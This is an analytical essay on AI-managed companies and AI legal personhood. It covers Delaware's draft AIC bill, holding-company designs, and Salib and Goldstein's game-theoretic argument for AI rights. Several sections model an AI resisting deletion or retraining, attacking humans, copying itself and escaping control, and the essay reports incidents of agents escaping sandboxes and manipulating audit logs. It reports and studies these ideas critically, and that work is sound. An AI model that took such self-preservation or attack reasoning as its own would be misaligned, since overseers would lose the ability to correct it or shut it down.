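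One AIC may not own another, and an AIC that loses its member must dissolve. These rules would keep founders from using the new form to set up either of Bayern's constructions, the company with no members or the pair of companies that own each other. But the draft adds two chapters to the state code without changing the law on ordinary LLCs, so anyone who wants an ownerless company could still try to create one as an ordinary LLC.

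The member designates an AI agent as manager, and the agent runs the business within a purpose that the member files with the state. If the AIC loses its agent, the member has to run the company and find a replacement within 30 days. The member can also retrain the agent, rewrite the company's purpose or dissolve the company. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that an AIC could sue at its agent's direction, but the June draft lets only the member sue to enforce the company's rights.

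Managers normally owe a company fiduciary duties, which are legal duties of loyalty and care. The draft places these on the member instead, perhaps because nobody could collect damages from the agent. The agent must follow the operating agreement and the statute, and document every action in a signed record. For drafting purposes, "person" includes the AI agent when it refers to the manager, but this does not make the agent a legal person, because the property and the debts belong to the AIC.

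Fraud and many other wrongs depend on what the defendant knew or intended, which is hard to establish for software. Under the draft, a court would therefore presume that the agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent holds or "can derive" from its structure, abilities and training. It would also presume that the agent intended its own acts and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent individual could foresee.

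If an AIC sold heaters with a wiring fault, and its agent could have recognised the danger from engineering texts in its training data, the customer would not need to find an email in which someone admitted knowing about it. This is an advantage over suing a company whose software made the decision and whose staff knew nothing. However, the presumption may be too broad, since a large language model could derive an enormous number of facts from its training, and the draft does not explain how a company might rebut it. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a law firm's briefing, also calls the presumption's practical effect uncertain.

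### Capital and the owner's liability

To count as adequately capitalised, an AIC must meet five conditions:

1. It can continue as a going concern.
2. It has sufficient capital for its line of business.
3. It can pay its debts as they fall due.
4. Its assets exceed its liabilities, including possible future ones, by more than a minimum amount.
5. It holds at least that minimum amount in cash or something close to cash.

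The draft lets the Secretary of State set the minimum. If it were $100,000, an AIC with liabilities of $250,000 would need assets of more than $350,000, of which at least $100,000 would have to be cash or very short-term securities. Condition 2 specifies no figure, so a creditor could argue that even an AIC above the minimum had too little capital for its activities.

The draft gives the member the usual limited liability and adds a further protection. If the AIC was adequately capitalised when it acted, a plaintiff cannot hold the member liable solely by arguing that the AIC was the member's instrument or agent. The member loses this protection by using the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, which here includes conduct the member should have known was illegal. The member also loses it by letting the AIC do business that the member knew, or should have known, fell outside the stated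 purpose. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez omit this second exception from their summary.

A separate clause could remove much of the protection, because it requires the member to keep adding capital "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized" and lets a creditor enforce that duty. Suppose the AIC in the example causes an accident and owes $5 million. It had enough capital when it acted, so the liability clause protects the member. But its debts now far exceed its assets, so the contribution clause seems to require the member to add several million dollars.

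A court could limit the contribution duty to ordinary shortfalls, leaving the accident victims to share roughly $350,000 with the other creditors. If it instead applied the words literally, the liability shield would cover very little. Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that the draft aims to protect owners, so he presumably had the narrower duty in mind. Even under a literal reading, creditors could reach only the assets of the entity that owns the AIC, and the people behind that entity may also have limited liability. Applicants must prove that they are adequately capitalised when they apply, but a claim made years later can be paid only from the money they still have.

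The legislature should settle this before it debates whether the shield is too generous, because the two readings give opposite answers.

### A trial with warnings and a time limit

A company's name must contain "AIC" or the full phrase. Before dealing with a counterparty, an AIC must disclose:

- its owner's name, contact details and registration number
- that the owner and the AIC have liability protections
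- that Delaware does not endorse the product or service
- when the trial will end, and that officials may stop it sooner
- where to complain
- that any dispute goes to the Court of Chancery, the state's business court

These warnings let a supplier demand payment in advance or refuse the deal, but they don't protect a pedestrian whom an AIC's delivery robot knocks down. The draft allows tests only with counterparties, and it defines a counterparty as an "entity", a term that excludes individuals. Read literally, it would let an AIC sell to businesses but not to consumers. The drafters may not have intended that, since the required notice mentions consumer complaints, but it would be a sensible restriction for a first trial.

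A committee would decide which applicants to admit. Its ten voting members would include the Secretary of State, the Attorney General, the Chief Justice and the chair of the AI Commission. The committee could exempt an applicant from particular state laws and licensing rules if the responsible agency agreed, but criminal and consumer protection laws would always apply. Banking is the only line of business the draft excludes.

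The Secretary of State would have broad power. She would chair the committee, appoint two of its members and set the minimum capital, and she or her designee would run the sandbox. If she had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, she could immediately suspend a participant and order its AIC to dissolve, without first going to court. Applicants would have to swear that they have the technical ability to shut the agent down. Most records that participants submit would be closed to the public, and nobody could appeal the committee's decisions on admission. Officials could therefore stop a bad trial easily, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether they should have stopped one.

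Each test could last up to 24 months. The sandbox would have to open within six months of enactment and would run for 30 months, so a company that joined a year after it opened would have at most 18 months for its test. The Act would expire 36 months after enactment.

Two of the deadlines are poorly suited to the purpose of the trial. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez promise legislators a full record on which to base permanent law. But interim reports are optional, and the committee's final report is not due until six months after the last test ends, when the Act may already have expired. Participants must keep their records for two years after they leave the sandbox, but people with claims against a dissolved AIC can have three years to sue. If someone sues in the third year, the owner may already have lawfully deleted the agent's logs.

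### Objections in Delaware and Washington

David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Bloomberg Law that the idea "seems like a solution in search of a problem" and that he worried about "outsourcing liability". Patibanda-Sanchez answered, "We're not trying to shield liability", and said the state wanted to define who is liable when something goes wrong. But Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that the liability shield is a company's incentive to take part.

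The two statements are compatible, because a law can identify a defendant and also protect that defendant's owner. But the owner's protection needs a separate justification. TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run* quotes Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, who told the *Financial Times* that he expects an "overly generous liability shield" without a developed policy reason for it. The best available reason is that everyone else gets capital, records and warnings in exchange for the owner's protection. Nobody can judge that exchange while the minimum capital is unknown and the contribution duty is unclear.

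Hoffman's first point is also stronger because the new form is voluntary. A firm that wants legal certainty and does not mind supervision has a reason to apply, but a founder who wants to avoid responsibility can use an ordinary LLC and disclose much less. The sandbox would tend to attract companies that were already fairly easy to hold to account, so a good record there would be weak evidence about companies outside it.

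Christopher Bruner, a business law professor at the University of Georgia, told WHYY that there was "no overarching regulatory plan" for the damage that AI-governed companies could cause. He hoped that officials would keep hazardous businesses out but could not tell from the proposal whether they would. The text supports his complaint, because applicants have to describe the risks to the public but no rule excludes dangerous activities as such. When Spotlight Delaware asked Zeberkiewicz whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, he said "fair enough" and added that he did not believe a company would do that in the real world. Such a company would still need federal permission, since Delaware can waive only its own rules, but many less extreme businesses could also injure strangers.

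Reports of AI agents escaping from test environments made the name "sandbox" awkward. State senator Stephanie Hansen supported the project in 2025, when Delaware News quoted her as saying it would put Delaware ahead of other states. In September 2026, she told WHYY that the incidents gave her "a lot of pause". Callahan replied that those agents had escaped from sealed computing environments, while Delaware was proposing a legal framework. He compared the difference to that between a firewall and a fire code. Meyer also rejected calls to slow down, describing the plan as "some loose regulation" within a confined space, with some human control over the technology.

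Callahan's distinction is correct, but his fire code relies partly on records that the agent writes about itself. Fasken points to recent incidents in which agents manipulated audit logs, and asks how officials could verify compliance if an agent can influence the evidence. The draft lets the Secretary of State inspect an AIC's records but does not require an independent system to produce them. Fasken also describes limits that developers would encode in the agent and that the agent would check before acting. The June draft does not require such limits. If a later version does, it would answer part of Bruner's objection.

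On 26 October 2026, James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Meyer to ask for documents about the proposal, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). He feared that the AIC could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless acts. He also raised the possibility of regulatory capture, in which companies use rules they helped shape to keep competitors out. WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency* reports that the request covered "internal AI chat logs" and set a deadline of 9 November.

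Delaware was still considering the bill when *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) described it on 19 November. On 30 November, Fasken reported that the bill was waiting for the legislature to return in January 2027. Because the bill imposes a tax and fees, it will need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house.

### An AI as manager and an AI under a holding company

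Delaware's draft puts an AI agent in charge without making it a legal person. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* proposes to make the AI a legal person first, which would let it manage an LLC or a partnership in its own name under existing law.

The article proposes this for a future in which AI has self-awareness, agency and a distinct intelligence, and only if AI creates more value as a manager than as a tool. It would confine AI managers to private firms other than corporations, which it treats as more consequential. The restriction is easy to apply, but a firm's legal form is only a rough guide to the harm it can do. A private LLC could run a chemical plant, while a corporation might own one pizza shop. It is also unclear why self-awareness should matter to an argument about value, since software without it might manage a firm well.

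The article would allow AI to serve as a partner, among other roles. General partners are personally liable for the firm's debts, so if an AI partner had no assets, the other partners would have to pay them. Legal personhood would allow a creditor to sue the AI, but the creditor would collect nothing unless the AI also owned property.

Brensing, an independent researcher, instead proposes two companies. The AI runs an operating company, which has a defined purpose and can own property and make contracts. A holding company above it, controlled by a human, retains liability and can veto the AI's decisions or shut it down. Brensing reports that a pilot using limited companies in the EU is under development.

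The structure resembles Delaware's, where a business entity would own each AIC during the trial. The main difference is the owner's liability. If the packaging supplier from the earlier example sued a properly funded AIC, the AIC's owner would normally owe nothing. In the two-company design, the supplier could seek payment from the holding company once the operating company ran out of money, provided courts enforced the liability the holding company is supposed to retain.

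Brensing considers the objection that this only moves the problem up one level, because the people behind the holding company may have limited liability too. He replies that a court could pierce the veil if they used the structure to evade their obligations, and that victims would at least know where to start. The first reply is weaker than the second, because veil piercing requires a victim to show misuse, and an honest owner of an underfunded holding company may not have misused it. Requiring the holding company to have a minimum amount of money would protect victims more reliably.

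His design is also open to his own criticism of current law. He argues that holding humans responsible becomes a formality once AI systems really make the decisions, yet he relies on a human-controlled company to veto those decisions and answer for them. A veto works if the AI makes ten large purchases a month, because a person has time to read about each one. If the AI made ten thousand small trades an hour, the veto would be mostly nominal, although the power to shut the system down would still matter.

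The four schemes divide ownership, management and payment as follows.

| Scheme | Who owns the company | Who manages it | Who pays its debts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina's companies bill | Unclear from press accounts; The Next Web reports that human shareholders would be optional | Algorithms or AI, with a human representative for some acts in the DAO form | The company; in the DAO form, also a human promoter for obligations at formation |
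| Delaware's draft AIC bill | One member, which must be a Delaware business entity during the trial | An AI agent that the member designates | The AIC; also the member after fraud, wilful illegality, undercapitalisation or business outside the stated purpose |
| AI as manager, in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* | The members or partners of a private, noncorporate firm, possibly including the AI | The AI, as a legal person | The firm, and any partners with personal liability; the AI only if it owns assets |
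| Two companies, in Brensing | A holding company under human control | The AI, subject to the holding company's veto and shutdown | The operating company, then the holding company |

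## The case for giving AI systems legal rights of their own

Under Delaware's draft, an AI agent can run a company, but the company's owner can retrain or replace the agent at any time. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that this kind of power becomes dangerous once an AI system is capable enough to resist it. They propose AI personhood as a way to protect people.

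The argument concerns AI systems that have goals partly in conflict with people's, can predict how people will respond to them, and are moderately powerful. A moderately powerful system has some chance of escaping human control but would risk a great deal in a fight. Legal rights would make little difference for weaker or stronger systems, because people can switch off a weaker one, and one that could defeat humanity without losing anything would have no reason to bargain.

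### Why both sides attack

An AI system is currently its developer's property. If its goals overlap with the developer's by 40 per cent, and a replacement's would overlap by 80 per cent, the developer has a strong reason to delete or retrain it. Either would prevent the AI from achieving its goals, so it has a reason to resist. The police and perhaps the army would side with the developer, which gives the AI a reason to disable them too. The developer gets most of the benefit of a shutdown, but everyone bears the risk of retaliation.

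Salib and Goldstein model the relationship between people and an AI as a two-player game in which each side can attack or ignore the other. Attacking means trying to permanently stop the other side from pursuing its goals, which for people includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. Ignoring means leaving the other side alone.

| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000, people 1,000 | AI 5,000, people 0 |
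| AI ignores | AI 0, people 5,000 | AI 3,000, people 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If people ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to people. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by ignoring each other. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

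Only the order of the numbers matters, and it depends on assumptions about war. Salib and Goldstein assume that a successful attacker gains the loser's resources, that fighting destroys some of them, that striking first is an advantage, and that a war in which both sides attack is the most destructive. If a lone attacker got only 2,500, neither side would want to attack a peaceful opponent. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might describe the situation, and they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape. The table shows what follows if a surprise attack leaves the attacker better off than peace would, which is uncertain.

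Threatening the AI with punishment would not help, because an AI that already expects people to delete it has nothing more to lose.

### Why a right not to be deleted is too weak

In Salib and Goldstein's model, a right against deletion, like the laws that protect animals from cruelty, would not stop people from exploiting AI. They suppose that the right makes people treat an obedient AI somewhat better, which raises its payoff to 1,500. The AI then obeys, because fighting would give it only 1,000. People still exploit it, because they get 3,500 by doing so and would get 3,000 by leaving it alone.

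This peace depends heavily on the starting payoffs. Suppose the lone attacker's payoff is 3,999 instead of 5,000. The AI needs more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, and people need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting the AI to leaving it alone. Dividing 3,999 between them cannot satisfy both, because together they need more than 4,000.

The AI would also have reason to doubt that the right would last. People lose whatever the AI gains under this arrangement, so they become more tempted to withdraw the right as the AI's work becomes more valuable. If they expect the AI to become stronger, they also have a reason to attack it while they can still win.

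### How contracts change the game

Ordinary trade has the same structure on a smaller scale. A buyer does best by taking the goods without paying, and a seller by taking the money without delivering. If each expects the other to cheat, they don't trade. A court that enforces contracts removes the gain from cheating, so both can keep their promises and end up better off.

People and an AI could not prevent conflict by signing a peace treaty, because if one side broke it successfully, the other would have no court left in which to sue. They could make small contracts, though. A laboratory might give the AI computing time in exchange for a vaccine design, and if the AI could own property and sue, a court could enforce that deal like any other. Today the AI's owner could confiscate the computing time, or the laboratory could refuse to provide it, and the AI would have no legal remedy.

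Salib and Goldstein suppose that each such deal is worth 3 to each side, while a successful attack is worth 5,000. But an attack ends trade, which could otherwise continue indefinitely. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned 5,001.

| | People attack | People trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000, people 1,000 | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI trades | AI 0, people 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

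The best choice now depends on what the other side does. An AI should trade if it expects people to trade, but it should still attack if it expects an attack, because a payoff of 1,000 is better than nothing. This is a stag hunt, a game named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. It has two stable outcomes, peaceful trade and war, so legal rights make peace possible but don't guarantee it.

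The more valuable trade is to an AI, the less it needs to trust people. If a lifetime of trade is worth 6,000 to the AI, it should trade only if it thinks the chance of a human attack is below one half. If trade is worth 10,000, it should trade unless that chance exceeds five in six. Salib and Goldstein therefore want people to grant the rights early, before AI systems are strong enough to fight. People could take everything a weak AI produces, so agreeing to share it would mean giving something up, which would make the agreement a believable sign that they intend to cooperate.

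Their calculation values a deal made many years from now as much as one made today. If an AI is impatient enough, no number of future deals would outweigh the gain from attacking, although they write that discounting the future would in general just mean that more deals were needed. If the AI values each deal at a fraction *d* of the one before, an endless series of deals is worth 3/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. With one deal a day, an AI that discounted the future by more than about 20 per cent a year would always do better by attacking. Larger or more frequent deals would make trade more attractive. A small daily chance that people will cancel the arrangement would make it less attractive, and so would a known retirement date, because an AI with a month left has little future trade to lose.

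The model also fixes the gain from attacking at 5,000, no matter how long the two sides have been trading. If trade makes people richer, an AI would have more to seize each year, and it might do best to trade for decades and then attack.

Evidence from human conflicts gives some support to the idea that trade promotes peace. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding that Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But in both studies the two sides were human, and neither could do all of the other's work.

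### Why these rights and not the vote

The proposal includes three main rights. The right to make contracts allows the AI to trade. The right to own property gives it a reason to trade, because it can keep what it earns. The right to sue in tort, the law of compensation for injury and damage, prevents people from forcing a bargain on the AI by threatening to destroy it.

Salib and Goldstein think political rights are probably unnecessary. If voting mainly determines who gets public money, AI systems with the vote would gain at people's expense, which is also the problem with the right against deletion. Few governments tax away the property of foreign companies or immigrants without citizenship, who often cannot vote, because doing so would end a profitable relationship. AI systems may therefore not need votes to protect their property from a future government. Salib and Goldstein make no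 firm prediction about political rights, but they firmly oppose giving AI systems rights to improve themselves, to reproduce or to keep their activities private, because each could let an AI become much stronger without people noticing in time.

The corporation is the precedent for these rights, because companies already hold all three in essentially every legal system. This is good evidence that courts can handle a nonhuman party with these rights and that a legislature can grant them without granting the vote. It is much weaker evidence that the rights keep the peace, since an ordinary company has no army and could not overthrow the state that registered it. The English East India Company, which did have an army, traded in India for about 150 years and then conquered much of the country.

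Company law also provides a model for controlling an AI that has rights. Once the AI has money and a business to lose, a court can fine it or ban it from a market, as courts do with companies. The threat of these penalties works only if AI agents respond to such losses, which is an empirical question.

### What if seizing pays better than trading?

Salib and Goldstein reply that a capable AI would prefer war only if war destroyed almost nothing. In their example, a war destroys 20 per cent of all resources, each side has an even chance of winning, and the winner takes what is left. Each side can expect an average of 40 per cent from fighting, so both would do better under any settlement that gives each of them more.

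The same arithmetic is less reassuring for people if the AI is stronger. If the AI had a 90 per cent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 5 per cent of resources, it could expect 85.5 per cent from fighting and people could expect 9.5 per cent. A peaceful settlement would still be possible, but people would keep at most 14.5 per cent. The bargaining argument explains why war might be avoided, but it does not show that people would get a decent share.

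People could improve their position by making war more damaging to the AI. Even a shutdown system that worked only some of the time would help. Salib and Goldstein also suggest a system that could cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency, which might hurt an AI far more than it hurt people.

They accept that rights could make the danger worse. A moderately powerful AI might trade peacefully, use its earnings to become much stronger, and then attack when people could no longer win. To prevent this, they would attach duties to the rights. An AI could not buy weapons or political influence, or improve its own abilities without human oversight, and it might have to report how it used its computing power. A court would fine an AI for violations according to how much they helped it escape control, even if they had not yet hurt anyone.

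These duties would protect people only if someone could detect violations. Salib and Goldstein nevertheless conclude that where rights matter, they are more likely to reduce the danger than to increase it. That conclusion depends on their claim that war with a moderately powerful AI is practically certain without rights. If developers could control such systems through monitoring and retraining, the comparison would change, because rights would then give money and legal protection to systems that people were already containing.

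### What if the AI can copy itself?

Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems a right to reproduce. Unlike raising a child, which takes years, copying an AI is about as easy as copying a file, and they worry that copies could soon outnumber people and coordinate well enough to make attacking them worthwhile.

In *Should AIs be people too?* (2026), Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, argues that copying makes AI personhood different from any earlier kind. One of his concerns is that an AI could mass-produce voters. That is a strong argument against giving AI systems the vote, but Salib and Goldstein's proposal would work without AI voting rights.

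Copying also complicates contracts. Suppose a laboratory pays an AI for a vaccine design, and the AI then runs as a thousand copies, one of which sells the design to a competitor. A court would have to decide whether the laboratory can collect from that copy alone or from all thousand. Salib and Goldstein do not settle how to count AI systems, but they suggest that copies with identical goals that can coordinate are one decision-maker, which would be a reason to make them share their debts. That suggestion is less convincing if the copies work for different customers for a year and develop different goals.

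A ban on copying would also be hard to enforce. An AI that had escaped its developer's control could run copies on rented servers in several countries, and a court could punish only the copies it found.

### What if human labour loses its value?

In Salib and Goldstein's argument, peace between people and AI systems lasts only while people have something to sell. People could sell land and other resources for a time, but in the long run their work would have to remain useful to AI systems.

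This argument relies on comparative advantage, the economic principle that a producer can gain by buying a service from someone who is worse at it. For example, Alice, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour, could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees. Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Alice should hire Betty even though Alice is faster.

An AI can copy itself, so its time is not scarce in the way a person's is, but its computing power might be. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible. Chips that are controlling a repair robot can't search for primes, so the AI might pay people to maintain its servers. People don't need advanced chips to live, so hiring them would leave more computing power for the search.

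The argument fails if energy is the scarce resource, because people need energy too. Salib and Goldstein accept that in that case an AI would do better to take the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They reply that a very capable AI might develop fusion power and end the shortage. But it might also find a way to make chips cheaply, which would make energy scarce again.

Comparative advantage also leaves out theft. Alice gains by hiring Betty instead of doing the work herself, but she might gain more by taking Betty's house if nobody could stop her. Similarly, an AI might gain more by taking the land and power that people use than by trading for their work, even if their work still had some value.

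If the conditions hold, Salib and Goldstein think people could become very rich. AI systems might pay people well for maintenance work and supply new medicines in return, and people might still hire one another for jobs that AI systems passed up for more valuable work. Rapid progress in some industries could also make their products cheap, so that a larger share of spending went to human work that improves more slowly, as happened when farming and manufacturing became more productive.

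Property rights might also increase output. An AI that keeps some of its earnings has a reason to look for useful work that nobody assigned to it. This benefit would disappear if developers could get the same effort through training, without paying the AI.

### Personhood fitted to the problem

Salib and Goldstein would give every sufficiently capable AI roughly the same three rights. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) instead recommends a different combination of rights and obligations for each role AI comes to play. It defines personhood as an "addressable bundle of obligations", some owed by the AI to society and others by society to the AI. "Addressable" means that others can identify the AI and hold it to its obligations. Kurki's Bundle Theory describes how personhood already divides into parts, and under this proposal lawmakers would combine those parts as needed.

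*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* compares a harmful AI agent that has no owner to a ship, which a court can hold answerable when its owner is out of reach. Such an agent mainly needs obligations to other people. A community might also come to regard an AI as a kind of elder and part of the community's identity, and feel a duty to care for it. That AI would be like a river with legal personhood, and the important obligations would be those that people owe to it.

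The approach is practical because a legislature could make an abandoned trading agent liable for its debts without deciding whether anyone may delete it. But giving a powerful AI mostly duties would be risky. In Salib and Goldstein's game, an AI with duties and no rights has nothing to lose by attacking. Even a weak AI would need some property of its own, or nobody could collect its debts.

### Persons that law creates and persons that law recognises

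Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, read the ship and river cases differently. In *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), naming the casks let an American court decide who should have them, even if some possible owners were unknown or absent. The court did not treat the wine as a person. They argue that the legal person in the river cases is an organisation of human beings with rights and duties concerning the river, not the river itself.

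Alexander and colleagues divide legal persons into two kinds, which they consider mutually exclusive. The law creates fictional persons, such as companies, and a legislature can abolish them. The law merely recognises non-fictional persons, such as human beings, who exist whether or not anyone registers them. The United Nations calls this official recognition "legal identity", and it brings basic rights such as the right to life and freedom from slavery. Alexander and colleagues also argue that continuing to treat every future AI system as an object would strain the law, for example if people wanted to marry their companion robots or leave them an inheritance.

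This distinction creates a difficulty for Salib and Goldstein, who want to give a company's rights to the AI system itself. If the legal person is a fiction created by law, the AI would only manage it, and the result would be close to an AI-run company with no owner. If the AI system itself is the person, and the law only recognises it, its rights go well beyond contract, property and tort. Under Kurki's theory, a legislature could choose a position between the two, but Alexander and colleagues quote a New York judge who said in 2015 that no such position exists.

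The distinction also affects how far an AI could rely on its rights. A legislature can withdraw a status it created for its own purposes. Salib and Goldstein regard this as an advantage, because if AI systems became dangerous, people could override their rights with less moral concern than overriding human rights would raise. But their game requires the AI to believe that trade will continue. If one AI's attack could lead a legislature to cancel the rights of all the others, even a peaceful AI would have to allow for that risk.

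### Rights for the AI's own sake

One argument is that the law should recognise sentient AI systems because things can go well or badly for them. Brakel, who opposes AI personhood, quotes the Sentience Institute's view that legal personhood is an important way to respect the interests of sentient beings. The institute expects legal rights to improve the lives of sentient AI systems, as they did for groups of people previously denied them. Sentience is an intrinsic reason for personhood in Kurki's sense, so the corporate precedent does not support this argument.

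Salib and Goldstein think advocates of AI welfare should put less weight on sentience. Philosophers disagree about whether consciousness is enough for moral status or whether a being must also feel pleasure or pain, and scientists disagree about what produces consciousness. People also have a poor record of making sacrifices for other species, as factory farming shows. Salib and Goldstein suggest that contract and property rights would let an AI pursue whatever is good for it, without anyone first having to determine what that is.

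The right to make contracts would help only an AI that could earn enough from its work to pay for its computing power. If a company cannot pay its debts, a court can close it and divide its assets, and nobody supposes that the company has suffered. But a sentient AI would stop running if nobody wanted to buy its work.

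## The case against any legal personhood for AI

Salib and Goldstein's proposal works only if courts can hold an AI to its agreements. In 2017 the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued that courts would struggle to do this. They were responding to a suggestion in the European Parliament that advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons", and they concluded that the law should never grant personhood to a purely synthetic system.

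Like Kurki, they accept that a legislature could give a machine some of a legal person's rights and duties. But they think a legal system exists mainly to serve the people it already recognises, and they expect the change to leave those people worse off.

### A debtor with nothing behind it

Their first concern is that people would use an AI person to escape liability. Suppose a delivery firm's robot knocks down a pedestrian. If the robot is the legal person responsible, the pedestrian has a claim against a machine that may own nothing, while the firm keeps the delivery fees. Firms would then have a reason to give robots the work most likely to injure someone. A court might pierce the veil and hold the firm liable, but courts rarely do this, and in some legal systems they may have no power to do it for a new kind of person.

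Some opponents of legal personhood for AI rely on the precedent of the International Tin Council, which governments set up by treaty. In the 1980s the council ran up large debts trying to control the price of tin. When the price collapsed, it could not pay. Its creditors sued the member states, but the House of Lords held in 1989 that the contracts were with the council alone and found no rule that would make its members pay.

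Bryson and colleagues' second concern is an AI person with no one behind it. A court that pierced the veil would then find no one else to hold liable. The law could require a robot's maker to give it some money, but the robot could spend it. A human who cannot pay damages can still apologise or go to prison, but they think neither would mean much for a robot.

The first concern is well founded, but it applies to companies too. The delivery firm can already put its robots in an LLC with few assets, so AI personhood would make matters worse only if it were easier to abuse than incorporation. The tin case supports the narrower conclusion that a legislature creating a new kind of legal person should decide in advance who pays when that person cannot. Delaware's drafters tried to do this with their capital rules, although the result is unclear. Bryson and colleagues also allow that very careful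 planning might produce ways to hold a robot to account, which is hard to reconcile with a permanent ban.

They also argue that nobody is morally obliged to give robots rights, partly because nobody has to build robots that would deserve them. That is a reason not to build such robots, but it does not settle how to treat one that somebody builds anyway. It also does not address Salib and Goldstein's view that a capable AI without rights would be dangerous whether or not it can suffer.

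### How Europe dropped the electronic person

In a non-binding resolution of February 2017, the European Parliament (2017) asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to consider six ways of dealing with damage caused by robots. Bryson and colleagues attacked the sixth, which was to create, "in the long run", a status of electronic person for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. These robots would then have to make good any damage they caused. The other options concerned insurance, compensation funds and a public register. One would have let manufacturers, owners and users limit their liability by paying into a fund. This would have given them much of what incorporation offers without creating a new legal person. The resolution also stated that, for the time being, responsibility must lie with a human.

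In April 2018, experts in robotics, law, medicine and ethics sent the European Commission an open letter opposing legal personhood for robots. They called the proposed status "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic" (Cuddy, *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU*, 2018). The letter had more than 150 signatories from 14 EU countries (MIT Technology Review, *Europeans are arguing over whether robots should have rights*, 2018), and 257 signatories by June (RENFORCE Blog, 2018).

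The signatories rejected both obvious models for robot personhood. If a robot had the status of a natural person, it might acquire rights that they thought would conflict with the European Convention on Human Rights. They argued, in a passage that UP' Magazine quotes, that company status would not fit either, because a company has natural persons who represent and direct it. The first objection does not really address what the resolution proposed, which was to make robots pay for damage, not to give them human rights. The second is true of nearly every existing company, but Bayern's two LLCs that own each other would have no such people. The signatories could reply that legislatures should close that gap in company law instead of opening another.

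In November 2019, the New Technologies Formation of an expert group appointed by the European Commission gave a more practical answer. It considered what would happen if a self-driving car were liable for its own accidents. Someone would have to give the car money or pay its insurance premiums. If the money ran out, victims would seek compensation from whoever benefited from the car, which the experts called "piercing the electronic veil". If the money covered what victims would receive under existing rules, making the car a legal person would be a formality.

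This is a good argument about accidents, and it applies to any AI system whose only legal function is to pay damages. It applies much less to contracts, where the question is often whether a deal binds anyone at all. *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a critical assessment of the experts' report, objects to the "radical exclusion" of electronic personhood. But the experts had confined their conclusion to liability and expressly took no position on the future of company law, including whether an AI could sit on a board.

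The European Parliament abandoned the idea of legal personality for AI in 2020. Its resolution *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, adopted by 626 votes to 25, states that harm involving AI is "nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with the systems", so AI systems do not need to be legal persons. Where nobody can trace an injury to a particular decision, lawmakers can make everyone who creates, maintains or controls the risk liable.

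Electronic personhood was meant to help victims who could not work out whom to blame. It lost that purpose once Parliament accepted that the law could hold the people in control of an AI liable without proof of fault. The experts' point that a robot can pay only what someone has given it removed the remaining advantage. This reasoning is weakest where it relies on "nearly always". If an AI agent has escaped its operator, or its operator has disappeared, a victim would benefit from the agent having its own money, although a public compensation fund would serve the victim just as well.

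Europe has not adopted all the alternatives either. The Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive, then announced that it would withdraw it. In CDT's *Open Letter to the European Commission* (2025), civil society groups complained that the withdrawal left legal gaps. The main EU measure is now *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), a revised law on defective products. It makes manufacturers liable regardless of fault and covers AI and other software, as LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025) explains. Victims who face excessive technical difficulty have less to prove, and EUbusiness notes that there will always be a business in the EU they can claim against.

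The new rules cover products that reach the market after 8 December 2026 (Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive*). Products already on sale stay under the 1985 regime, but one that is substantially updated may fall under the new rules (Jones Day, *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026).

The directive would help a pedestrian injured by a badly designed robot, but not the packaging supplier whose customer, an AI agent, never paid, because an unpaid bill is not damage from a defective product. The supplier would have to rely on national contract law. The directive also lets each country decide whether an AI system's operators, as opposed to its makers, are strictly liable for the harm it does.

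### American laws against AI personhood

Two American states have gone further than Europe and prohibited AI personhood, for reasons that had little to do with compensation. Idaho's 2022 statute provides that AI, animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood". According to Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, the law's sponsor warned her colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. Utah prohibited AI personhood in 2024. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, which draws on conversations with state representatives, finds that legislators who denied AI personhood used genetics as their test.

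Companies would fail that test, but both states kept corporate personhood. The sponsor of Utah's bill said that it identified personhood as a human being, "and that's it", although the bill does not limit personhood to humans. A North Dakota bill was more consistent because it originally denied personhood to corporations as well. Legislators removed the prohibition and passed a general definition of "person" instead.

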